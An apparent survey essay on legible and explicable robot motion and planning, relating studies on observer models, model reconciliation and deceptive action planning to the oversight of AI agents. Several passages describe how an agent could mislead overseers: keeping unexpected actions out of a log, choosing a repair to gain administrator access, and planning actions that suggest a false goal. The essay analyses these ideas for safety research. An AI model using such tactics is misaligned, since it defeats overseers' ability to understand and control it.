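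Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, studied what people do when they want to be understood. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, both normally and in a way meant to show an observer which bottle they wanted, with the order varied between people. When trying to communicate, people moved more slowly, opened their hands earlier in the reach and often changed their grip. They rarely exaggerated the path. Two people in a pilot study exaggerated it strongly, but they already knew the research on legible robots.

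The researchers then gave a simulated arm different combinations of these cues and asked 30 people to guess its target. A correct guess scored the fraction of the video that had played by then, and a wrong guess scored 1, so lower was better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Changed grip | 0.515 |
| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.460 |
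| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse. Combined with a change of grip, it gave a score of 0.493, slightly better than no cues. Kebüde and colleagues copied the shape of the path from one of their human participants instead of optimising it, so the result is stronger evidence against exaggeration as a general rule than against the formalism. It also shows that a planner that models only the path of the hand can miss a lot.

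In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of generating motion and found that which ones worked better depended on the design of the robot arm and on how the researchers measured success. A method that worked on HERB may therefore not work on another arm.

### What the observer can see

Kebüde and colleagues suspected that exaggeration was hard to see in their videos because the arm was shown from one angle with little sense of depth. The original formalism assumes that the observer always knows exactly where the robot is. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, replaces that assumption. It projects the path onto a flat image, as the observer would see it, and calculates the cost there. A swing to the right is obvious from across the table but barely visible from the side. In the side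 view, the more distant of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the optimiser makes the hand swing upwards instead.

In a test with a simulated arm, people identified the goal correctly 20 per cent of the time when the path was designed without regard to their viewpoint, and 44 per cent of the time when it was designed for their viewpoint. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the researchers' other examples, both rates are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so paths meant to reveal the goal may have misled them.

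A simpler test with a dot showed how this can happen. The path designed for a side view rose at first, which suggested the more distant goal, and then had to come down to reach it. Several people thought the descent meant the dot was changing goals.

*Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, applies a similar idea to robot waiters, which signal their destination in the part of their path that a particular customer can see.

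Nikolaidis and colleagues also considered motion that passes behind an obstruction. Exaggerating the motion there can't help the observer guess the goal, so the optimiser keeps the hidden part of the path nearly straight and exaggerates, within the permitted limit, where the observer can see the robot. In one test, a dot had to cross a hidden area with a small window in it. The optimiser sent the dot past the window, and the 94 people in the study found this path significantly more legible than one planned as if everything were visible.

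An AI agent optimised to be legible in its log would have the same incentive. It would gain nothing by making its goal clear in actions the log does not record.

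## A robot in a hallway: which intention people need to see

Most of the people in these studies watched a robot without having to get past it. Two people who meet in a corridor need to settle which side each will take, but neither has to know where the other is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested whether the same is true when one of them is a robot.

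### Five strategies for passing

The researchers built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long from room dividers, with an easel at each end. In the first study, 45 people played factory inspectors who walked back and forth putting coloured stickers on the easels. A mobile robot travelled the other way at up to 0.33 metres per second, so they met on every crossing. Each person completed five trials of about 80 seconds, and the robot used a different strategy in each.

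| Strategy | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Destination | Made it clear which end of the corridor it was heading for |
| Fixed side | Made it clear that it would pass on one side, which the program had picked at random |
| Adaptive side | Predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other |
| Social Momentum | Detected which side the pair were starting to pass on and moved to reinforce it |
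| No signal | Headed for its end of the corridor and avoided collisions |

The first three strategies reward motion that raises the probability of the intended goal early, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score does, but they differ in what counts as a goal. Under the destination strategy, the possible goals are the two ends of the corridor. Driving straight toward one end is both the most efficient way to reach it and the clearest way to show that it is the goal, so legible and predictable motion are the same here.

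Goyal and colleagues measured how much people sped up and slowed down, and asked them to rate the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. After the experiment, they added a measure of how early each person and robot resolved the conflict between their paths. At every moment, they calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once that distance reached 0.8 metres and didn't fall below it again. The conflict-resolution time is the number of seconds between that moment and their closest approach, so a higher number is better. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoiding.

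| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People walked significantly more smoothly with each of the three strategies that signalled a side than with either of the others. The fixed-side robot also helped people settle the encounter almost a second earlier than the robot that gave no signal, but people rated the two equally competent. Only the two strategies that responded to the person scored significantly higher on competence. One participant complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

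Participants also rated whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, and their ratings did not differ significantly between strategies. This is probably because the robot always went to the other end of the corridor, so participants didn't need a signal to know its destination.

For the same reason, the study is a weak test of destination signals in general. In a lobby with several exits, knowing a robot's destination could make it much easier for people to predict where it will cross their path. The destination robot also left even more of the avoiding to people than the robot with no signal did, so they may have disliked it for being in the way. Several said it ignored where they were.

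The fixed-side strategy gives better evidence that the signal itself helped, because its side was random and it could not do well just by following the local convention. The pair settled the encounter earlier with this strategy, even though they passed on the customary side in only 51 per cent of encounters, compared with 81 per cent for the destination strategy and 76 per cent for no signal.

Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer conflict-resolution time as a sign that the person understood the robot's intention sooner. But a robot that swerves early widens the predicted gap even if the person notices nothing, so some of the improvement may come from the robot moving out of the way.

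### Pedestrians who are not paying attention

People in real corridors are often looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a parameter λ (lambda) in the formula for the observer's belief:

P(g | motion so far) = exp(−C(g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(g′)/λ)

Here C(g) is the cost of the motion so far if the robot's intention is g, and the sum covers every candidate intention g′. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot means to pass on the left and 2 if on the right. An attentive observer with λ = 0.25 gives the left a probability of 98 per cent. This falls to 73 per cent at λ = 1 and 56 per cent at λ = 4. As λ grows, the probability approaches 50 per cent, and the observer learns less and less from the motion.

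In Baker and colleagues' model, β has the same effect as 1/λ, but it describes how reliably the observer expects the agent to take the best step. An observer's uncertainty alone would therefore not show whether they were distracted or thought the robot was erratic.

In the second study, another 45 people listened to a spoken passage through earbuds while they walked, and answered questions about it on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive side or no signal. The researchers compared this distracted group with the undistracted participants from the first study. The distracted group reported about twice the mental demand (8.58 against 4.14 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 metres per second against 1.11).

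Participants rated all three strategies about equally in the questionnaires, with no significant differences, but they walked significantly more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no signal. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive side and 0.81 for no signal. A researcher relying only on the questionnaires would have concluded that the signals made no difference.

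Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence of this. The results don't test the formula either, because nobody measured the participants' beliefs or estimated λ for them. The distraction was fairly mild. The robot was slow, and 91 per cent of participants answered every question about the passage correctly.

All three conflict-resolution times were longer than in the first study, even when the robot gave no signal. Distracted people probably didn't understand the robot better, so the longer times are another reason not to treat the measure as a direct record of what people inferred.

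### Levels of intention

A robot in the corridor can be heading for the far easel, passing on the left and turning its wheels slightly, all at once. Each of these could count as its goal. Philosophers of action have made similar distinctions for people. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, describe three levels:

- A distal intention settles what to do, possibly well in advance, such as attending a conference.
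- A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation the person is now in.
- A motor intention guides the movement itself, such as how the fingers close around a cup.

The lower levels can reveal something about the higher ones, since people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it over. But a lower-level intention often fits several higher-level ones. *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* gives the example of someone aiming a ball at a large box, who may be tidying the room or practising her throw.

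In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) tested how people judge intentions from films that are cut short. In one experiment, participants watched a hand begin to move an object and judged whether the hand would lift, rotate or transport it. In another, they watched a series of three such actions and judged which shape the person was building. In two more, they judged whether a player in a game was cooperating. The researchers made some intentions more common than others, so that participants came to expect them. These expectations influenced judgements about shapes and cooperation more than judgements about single movements.

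Bayes' rule gives the same result. If two final aims make the next step equally likely, seeing that step leaves the observer's prior unchanged. An observer who feels sure of the final aim may then be relying almost entirely on what she expected beforehand.

The pedestrian avoids this difficulty because she needs to know only the robot's next commitment, which its motion can show directly. An overseer who can block an AI agent's commands is sometimes in the same position. With the agent repairing a program, the overseer urgently needs to know whether it is about to change the tests, and knowing that it wants them to pass would not settle that. But the pedestrian stops dealing with the robot once they have passed each other, while an overseer deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised also needs to know its larger aim.

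Sometimes no movement can show a robot's final destination early. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, had 32 people watch a robot move between six goals, with and without a distracting task. On some routes, the robot first had to cross an area where any path would be ambiguous. On these routes, people were confident of its goal for longer when it saved its expressive movement for later than when it tried to be legible at once. Dragan and Srinivasa's score, which gives the most weight to the earliest moments, would rate the less effective path higher.

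### Motion with a legibility dial

If legible motion helps only in some places, a robot needs a way to adjust how legible its motion is. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a motion generator with such a setting in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. The setting runs from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). They generated varied curved paths to a target, scored each path by how probable the target was at every point along it, giving more weight to earlier points, and ranked the paths by score. They then trained a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into new examples like those in its training data, to produce a path of any requested rank. A second model turns the path into robot movements.

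In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the robot always got to the target. At the most legible setting, it kept as far from the wrong block as an earlier generator did that could produce only highly legible motion. The scores changed smoothly as the researchers adjusted the legibility setting.

Shi and colleagues call the midpoint of the scale, 0, the most predictable setting, but the path in the middle of the ranking need not be the one people would expect. The score also depends only on where the hand is in relation to the two blocks, so it rewards unlimited exaggeration, as Dragan and Srinivasa's does without a limit on how inefficient the path can be.

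A related system, described in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), chooses the setting itself. The robot checks whether another object lies within an ellipse around its route to the target. If one does, the robot exaggerates its path, and otherwise it takes an efficient one. On a score that combines efficiency with distance from the wrong object, the system got 0.58 in ambiguous reaching scenes, slightly below the 0.61 of a generator that always exaggerates. In clear scenes it got 0.74, and the generator got 0.43. But the score gives more weight to distance when the objects are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart, so it favors the switch that the designers built in.

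Neither team tested its system on people, though Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran theirs on a real robot arm. Distance from the wrong object is a poor substitute for an observer's judgement, since Kebüde and colleagues found that an exaggerated path alone made people's guesses worse.

### Showing users what the robot has inferred

Unlike the robots discussed so far, a robot under shared control pursues the user's goal rather than its own. Someone with limited movement might steer a robot arm with a joystick while a program infers which object she wants and helps the arm towards it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, she cannot tell from an efficient path which one the program has inferred, so she keeps steering to be safe.

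Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm's motion show the program's best guess, θ*. They score each possible movement a by

legibility(a) = log π(a | θ*) − log max π(a | θ)

where π(a | θ) is the probability that a user who wanted θ would make that movement, and the maximum is over all the other objects. A movement that is equally likely for the tissue and the cup scores 0. One that is four times as likely for the tissue scores about 1.4. The program adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to a measure of how close the movement brings the arm to θ*, and picks the movement with the highest total. It takes more control as it becomes more confident and as the arm gets closer. If the user lets go of the joystick, it takes over completely.

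Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 20 people who steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each of 300 trials, the researchers stopped the dot and asked the participant whether the program had understood and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility | Said the program had understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Collaboration rating (out of 10) |
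|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people did little better than chance at guessing between the two targets. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 made the motion seem more intuitive but did not improve the collaboration rating, and some participants found the program too assertive.

In the second test, 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, they used 27 per cent less joystick input and rated the arm more intuitive (8.25 out of 10, up from 5.08), though each reach took 12 per cent longer. Only the simulation measured understanding directly, because the researchers did not stop the real arm to ask participants what it had inferred.

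Neither test examined what happens when the program is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forceful, legible motion towards the wrong object could be harder for a user to override. Such motion might also alert the user sooner, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

A robot can convey its guess about a user's goal through a screen or a voice. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm while the system gave no feedback, showed its guess on a tablet or announced it through headphones. Every form of feedback significantly increased the share of time in which the guess matched the user's goal. The inference program was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from people steering differently once they knew what it had inferred. This is some evidence that people correct a wrong guess when they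 know what it is.

Some versions gave only the most likely object, while others added the program's confidence in the alternatives. The extra detail did not significantly improve the match. Only the simple display raised trust significantly compared with no feedback, and only in the more cluttered of the two tasks.

In both systems, the guess that the user sees is also the one that steers the arm. The program may be wrong about what the user wants, but the signal accurately shows where the program is steering the arm. A language model's written statement of its goal is not guaranteed to match what guides its actions.

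## Planning with a model of the observer's expectations

People who watch a robot arm reach for something mostly expect it to take a short path, so a designer can guess what will surprise them. Guessing is harder when a plan consists of separate actions, such as collecting medicine, unlocking a cupboard and visiting two wards. People's expectations then depend on what they know about the building, the job and the robot's abilities.

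### Two versions of one task

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent and the observer separate versions of the planning problem, each containing the agent's possible actions, the current state and the goal. The agent plans with its own version, and the observer judges the plan by hers, which may be wrong about any of the three.

The framework also specifies what the observer sees and how well she reasons. If the only camera points at the storeroom door, she may not be able to tell whether the robot turns left or right outside it. She may expect the robot to follow the best possible plan, or accept any plan that works.

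An agent that takes an observer's expectations into account has to estimate what she expects it to do. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, point out that this depends on how she pictures the agent, not on how she would do the task herself. A nurse may know that the stairs are the quickest way up and still be surprised to see a wheeled robot heading for them.

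Chakraborti and colleagues define three measures within this framework:

- Explicability is how close a plan is to one the observer would have expected, given the goal she thinks the agent has.
- Legibility is how far the agent's behaviour narrows down its possible goals.
- Predictability is how far the actions so far narrow down what the agent will do next, for an observer who knows the goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability score rates a whole path by how well it fits expectations, so it is closer to explicability here.

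Suppose a robot has to take medicine from a storeroom to ward A, though it sometimes goes to ward B instead. It can leave by three routes and never turns back.

| Route | Time to ward A | Wards it could still be going to | Ways to finish the trip to ward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 minutes | A or B | 2 |
| Back corridor | 5 minutes | A or B | 1 |
| Garden path | 6 minutes | A | 2 |

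A nurse who knows the robot is going to ward A will expect it to take the main corridor because that is the quickest route, so this route is the most explicable. But the main corridor splits around a courtyard, and a porter who wants to keep out of the way can't tell which side the robot will take. The back corridor is more predictable because it doesn't split. Someone who doesn't know the robot's destination learns most about it if the robot takes the garden path, because that path doesn't lead to ward B.

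The observer can find a plan perfectly explicable and still be wrong about the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the agent might be doing something else and achieve the expected goal in the process. For example, the robot might be going to ward A to charge and drop off the medicine on the way. They also note that an agent can keep its plan explicable by doing the unexpected parts where the observer can't see them. An overseer who rewarded an AI agent for an explicable log would also be rewarding it for keeping unexpected actions out of the log.

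### When no known goal fits

The three measures make different assumptions about the observer. Legibility assumes she has several possible goals in mind, one of which is correct, while explicability assumes she has a single expectation, which may be wrong. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) combines the measures in one observer who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She also has an extra hypothesis, M₀, that the agent fits none of the models she has in mind, perhaps because it has a goal she hasn't thought of or has broken down.

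M₀ has a low prior and treats the agent as if it acted at random, so every possible behaviour has the same small probability. Apart from scaling, the measures become:

- explicability = 1 − P(M₀ | behaviour so far)
- legibility = P(the agent's real goal | behaviour so far), counting only the models the observer has in mind
- predictability = P(what the agent will actually do next | behaviour so far)

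Their example is an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. Suppose its manager gives each of these goals a prior of 0.45 and "something else" a prior of 0.10. The robot then makes a long detour. The probability of this detour is 0.02 for a robot fetching coffee, 0.001 for one fetching mail, and 0.05 for one choosing at random among 20 routes.

| Goal | Prior | Probability of the detour | Prior × probability | Share among named goals | Share overall |
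|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00900 | 95% | 62% |
| Mail | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 5% | 3% |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00500 | – | 35% |

If the manager considers only coffee and mail, the detour makes her almost certain which of the two the robot is doing. Once she allows that it could be doing something else, she has good reason to doubt that it is doing either.

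Including "something else" as a hypothesis can also change which route a planner should choose. Suppose the observer expects a more direct route with probability 0.3 if the agent wants coffee, 0.05 if it wants mail and 0.05 if it wants something else. After seeing that route, the observer would give coffee a probability of 86 per cent if considering only the named goals, and 83 per cent if also considering "something else". A planner that ignored "something else" would pick the detour, while one that included it would pick the direct route. Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on path cost approximates this effect.

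In practice, a planner also needs to estimate how likely the observed actions are under each goal. Persiani and Hellström do this with ordinary planning software. For each goal, they divide the minimum cost of a plan that reaches it by the minimum cost of one that also includes the observed actions. The closer this ratio is to 1, the more probable the actions are under that goal. For a robot that has entered the back corridor, the ratio for ward A is 4/5, or 0.8.

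The prior for "something else" is harder to justify. Sreedharan and colleagues used 0.01 in one calculation. With that value, and the rest divided equally between coffee and mail, the probability of coffee after the detour would be 91 per cent instead of 62.

M₀ also helps only when behaviour is surprising. The maid who had come to plant a forged letter took the key and unlocked the desk, exactly as a thief would. If the observer had given "something else" a prior of 0.10 and modelled it as a random choice among ten actions at each step, the observer would still be 97 per cent sure of theft.

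### Do people reason this way?

Sreedharan and colleagues tested three predictions of their account on online participants, using maps of the office.

They predicted that a detour would seem stranger if the robot had passed up more good alternatives. Participants rated how surprising the same kind of detour was on two maps, from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average was 8.2 on the map with more routes to the goal and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is small and comes from the 22 people who passed a check question.

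They also predicted that people would find a route equally explicable whether it fitted one known goal or two. Surprise ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases (p = 0.4), but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The account's strongest result concerns legibility. The probability an observer assigns to the correct goal can't exceed the total for all the known goals, so an inexplicable plan must also be illegible. The researchers told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing some other task, and added a plant and a bin to the map. One group saw the robot take a detour that made it impossible to reach the mail. By the older definition of legibility, they should have concluded that it was fetching coffee, but 27 of 30 said it was fetching neither. Of the 31 people who saw a more direct route,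 28 correctly answered coffee.

This tests inference, because the participants had to work out the goal themselves. However, the researchers did not show anyone the detour without the extra objects and the hint about other tasks. The result shows that people will use "something else" when the situation suggests it, but not how often they would think of it unprompted.

### Changing the plan or correcting the observer

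Suppose a cleaner is mopping the main corridor, so the hospital robot would have to move slowly along it and take 10 minutes. The robot knows this, but the nurse doesn't. It could take the main corridor anyway, because she expects it to, and lose five minutes. Or it could take the back corridor and tell her that the main corridor is wet.

Researchers call the second approach model reconciliation. The agent keeps its plan and looks for corrections to the observer's version of the task, usually the smallest set that would make the plan the best one there too. If the garden gate is also locked, the robot doesn't need to mention it, because the nurse already thinks the garden path is slower than the back corridor.

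Such a short explanation can stop working later. Suppose that instead of being locked, the garden path has a new shortcut that saves two minutes and a new gate that adds three. The robot can justify taking the back corridor without mentioning either change. If it later mentions only the shortcut, to explain some other trip, the nurse will think the garden route takes four minutes, and the earlier choice will look wrong again.

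*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested these ideas in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which a human commander has an out-of-date map of a damaged building. Twenty-two people first played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. People who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference, while those who had to be brief mostly marked the smallest set of differences that would explain the route.

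Another 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was the best possible. They could give up a few points to get corrections to their map. Most of those who asked for corrections then judged the route correctly. The researchers also compared the cost to the robot of each kind of plan.

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
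| A compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| The plan the commander expected | 16 | 0 |

The averages come from different sets of maps, so the comparison is rough, but conforming fully to the commander's expectations made the robot's plans much less efficient. Even so, people asked for an explanation of the expected plan about a third of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution. Compromise plans needed shorter explanations, but people asked about them roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, since both looked inefficient on their maps. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that weighs the loss of efficiency against the length of the explanation while choosing a plan.

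Conforming has another drawback that these figures don't measure. If the robot crawls down the wet corridor, the nurse will keep thinking the floor is dry. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that explicable plans can reinforce false beliefs about an agent in this way, and suggest that such plans might count as white lies.

When an agent's plan differs from what an overseer expects, correcting her expectations is usually better than changing the plan to match them. Suppose an AI agent that is repairing a program begins by deleting a folder of temporary files. This looks reckless to the overseer if she doesn't know that the tests have been running an old copy of the program from that folder. An agent trained only to do what she expected might edit the program first, and she would not learn about the real fault. But a correction must be true to be useful, and the overseer can check a claim about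 a folder far more easily than a claim about the agent's goal.

Correction also requires the agent to know what the observer believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method assumed this knowledge, and that a later version handled several possible sets of beliefs. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model so that the robot doesn't need this knowledge. When a user asks the wheelchair-mounted robot why it can't do something, the language model compares the question with the robot's records and reports the mismatch.

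The user can also correct the robot when it is wrong. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the program changes the record. In tests on 40 recorded situations, the system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79 per cent of the time. Some errors came from the names in the robot's records. One cupboard was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a list of plain-English translations raised the score to 92 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested the system with users.

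### The missing audience in story planning

IPOCL and Sabre test each action against the author's definitions, as if readers knew and accepted those definitions. They have no separate model of the task as the reader understands it. Sabre can represent what Tom thinks the merchant believes, but not what the reader believes about either character. This omission helps explain how a character such as Glaive's hungry guard can pass the planner's test and still behave in a way few readers would expect.

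Builders of story planners have sometimes made up for this by hand. Riedl and Young's list of plausible goals for the Aladdin characters was a simple observer model. The sentences in IPOCL's text that state what a character wants serve as corrections, because they give readers information that the planner already has.

A story planner with a full observer model could check whether readers have enough information to work out a motive, and add a scene if they don't. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) acknowledge in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that most research on explicability assumes an observer who reasons perfectly and expects the best plan. A story planner would need a looser model of what people expect, because readers accept hasty or foolish characters as long as they can see why the characters act that way.

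### Agents that learn, and agents built from language models

The framework assumes that the agent has an explicit planning problem, but a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) has only a learned tendency to act in certain ways. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends legibility to such programs by asking which of several learned behaviours an observer would infer. Persiani and Hellström trained agents to cross a tunnel while walking on cells of a particular colour. They then added a bonus for actions that distinguished an agent's behaviour from the others:

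score of an action = its learned value + α × log P(this behaviour | action, state)

As α rose from 0 to 5, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the chance of getting through the tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99 to 87 per cent. Most of the gain in legibility was already present at α = 1, where the score was 0.48 and the success rate was still 95 per cent. But the observer in these tests was a copy of the agent's own model, with access to every behaviour the researchers had trained, whereas a person would have to learn those behaviours by watching.

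People watching a program learn may not recognise that it has a goal. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analyses 816 statements in which observers tried to make sense of learning agents. The observers often mistook exploration, in which an agent tries actions to see what happens, for randomness or the lack of a goal. In Sreedharan and colleagues' terms, they had moved to M₀ because their idea of learning was too narrow.

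Language models might supply the framework's model of the observer. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) presents a system in which a language model reads a description of a situation and writes a model of the agent's possible goals and beliefs. The system then uses that model for Bayesian inference. This could give an overseer more candidate goals to consider, though the agent's actual goal might still be missing.

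In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 as a stand-in for the observer. They asked it whether a person would find a robot's plan explicable, legible or predictable, or would think it hid the robot's goal. On 20 plain descriptions, GPT-4 did about as well as 100 human participants. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 right. Of 20 people who watched a blurred video of one of the situations, 15 chose "can't say".

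That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. The test is still worth repeating on any model that stands in for an overseer, because the model can agree with people in ordinary cases and still fail to account for what those people can see.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" in another sense, to mean presenting an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that people can understand. This is closer to correcting the observer's model than to choosing actions that reveal a goal.

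It also assumes that the agent has one consistent picture of its task to present. Some language-model agents have two parts, a planner that sets sub-goals and an actor that carries them out. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two parts' representations of the current state. The mismatch rate was 26.5 per cent when Opus-5 filled both roles and 41.6 per cent when GPT-5.6-sol did. Among cases where the actor followed every sub-goal, 83 per cent still contained at least one mismatch. An explanation based on the planner's representation could therefore match the agent's actions but misdescribe the situation the actor was responding to.

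## Actions planned to suggest a false goal

An agent may mislead an overseer by accident if its planner and actor represent a task differently, but an agent with a model of its observer could do so on purpose. The most serious objection to using legibility for oversight is that any method that can find actions that make a true goal easy to infer can also find actions that do the same for a false one. Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser does this if its designers enter the wrong object as the goal.

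### The author behind the characters

In story planning, readers can miss the goal that the actions were chosen to serve, even though nobody is trying to hide it. Ware and Siler point out that the planner makes every decision in a story and the characters only appear to be agents. They compare the planner to a puppetmaster who must keep the puppets in character.

Ware (2018), in *Story Graphs*, gives the full rules of a game based on Tom's trip to buy medicine. The bandit wants Tom's coin and has two ways to get it. An armed character can rob an unarmed one, or can kill him and take the coin from his body. Suppose the author goal is for Tom to die. Three actions are enough:

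1. Tom sets out for the market and reaches the crossroads.
2. The bandit walks from her camp to the crossroads.
3. The bandit kills Tom.

Tom's plan to buy medicine explains his walk, and the bandit's plan to take the coin explains both of her actions. A reader who concludes that she wants money is right. But she could have got the coin by robbing him, so her greed doesn't explain why she killed him. The planner chose the killing because a robbery would have left Tom alive.

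A suspicious reader has two clues. Killing Tom and looting him takes two actions, while robbing him takes one, and the bandit never takes the coin, because Sabre leaves out events the author doesn't need. But readers are good at supplying motives, and since Ware's rules let Tom report the bandit to the guard, a reader could suppose she killed him to keep him quiet. The author can also remove the first clue by giving Tom a sword at the start. Nobody can rob an armed character, so killing him would then be the shortest way to get the coin.

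The program that ran Ware's game also chose between actions for reasons that no character had. It began with every action that a character's plans could explain, then removed actions until each computer-controlled character had at most one in any situation. One rule kept the shorter of two plans for the same goal, so the bandit would rob an unarmed Tom instead of killing him. Another removed the action that ruled out the most endings, though none of the characters cared how many endings remained. Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019) report in *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning* that players generally found these characters more believable than those in a control version.

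An AI agent with a hidden objective could choose its commands in a similar way. Suppose the agent repairing a program can fix the fault in either of two places, but one repair requires administrator access. The agent requests access and makes that repair, and the tests pass. Every command serves the repair, so an overseer who checks the commands one at a time will find nothing wrong, even if the agent chose that repair to get the access.

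The parallel fails in other ways. A story planner controls every character, while an agent controls only its own commands and must deal with people and programs that may not cooperate. The story planner's author goal is also written in a file that anyone can open, but nobody has such a file for a language model, which may not have a single stable objective.

Sabre has no model of the reader, so it also does nothing to mislead anyone. Readers overlook the author goal only because the characters have adequate motives of their own. They might still discover it by comparing many stories and noticing that Tom always dies. If Tom started with nothing worth stealing, for example, the bandit would have no reason to kill him, so the planner would have to find a different killer.

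### Choosing actions for their effect on a viewer

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra et al., 2023) describes a planner that models its audience. In Baker and colleagues' account, a viewer understands an action by planning in reverse. Chandra and colleagues reverse this again by choosing what the viewer should conclude and then searching for actions that lead a simulated viewer to that conclusion.

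Most of the examples take place in a kitchen with a robot and a living cube of cheese. Either may want to reach a pink tile or a green one, and the robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. The cheese is weak, so only 60 per cent of its attempts to move succeed, but the robot can push it. The program can make an animation of a helpful robot.

1. It picks 500 random starting positions.
2. From each one, it builds an animation a move at a time. After each possible move, the simulated viewer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every combination of goals.
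3. It chooses the move that gives the animation so far the highest score. The score is high if the viewer has been confident throughout that the robot is helping.
4. It keeps the best of the finished animations.

This score resembles Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, except that it uses the conclusion the viewer should reach in place of the robot's actual goal, G*. The robot in the animation has no goal of its own for that conclusion to match.

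The program can also change the viewer's mind partway through. Chandra and colleagues asked for a robot that seems helpful until a chosen moment and then turns out to be hindering. The program had the robot push the cheese to the pink tile, as if to help, and then keep pushing until the cheese was trapped against a wall. Until the robot reaches the tile, a viewer can't tell this animation from one in which it is helping.

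In another example, they fixed a single action, in which the robot pushes the cheese east, away from both tiles, and had the program generate what came before. In one version, a table blocks the short route to the pink tile and the cheese is going the long way round, so the push looks helpful. In the other, the cheese is heading straight for the tile, so the same push looks hostile. An overseer who sees only part of an agent's log can make a similar mistake, because whoever selects the earlier entries can change what a later one seems to mean.

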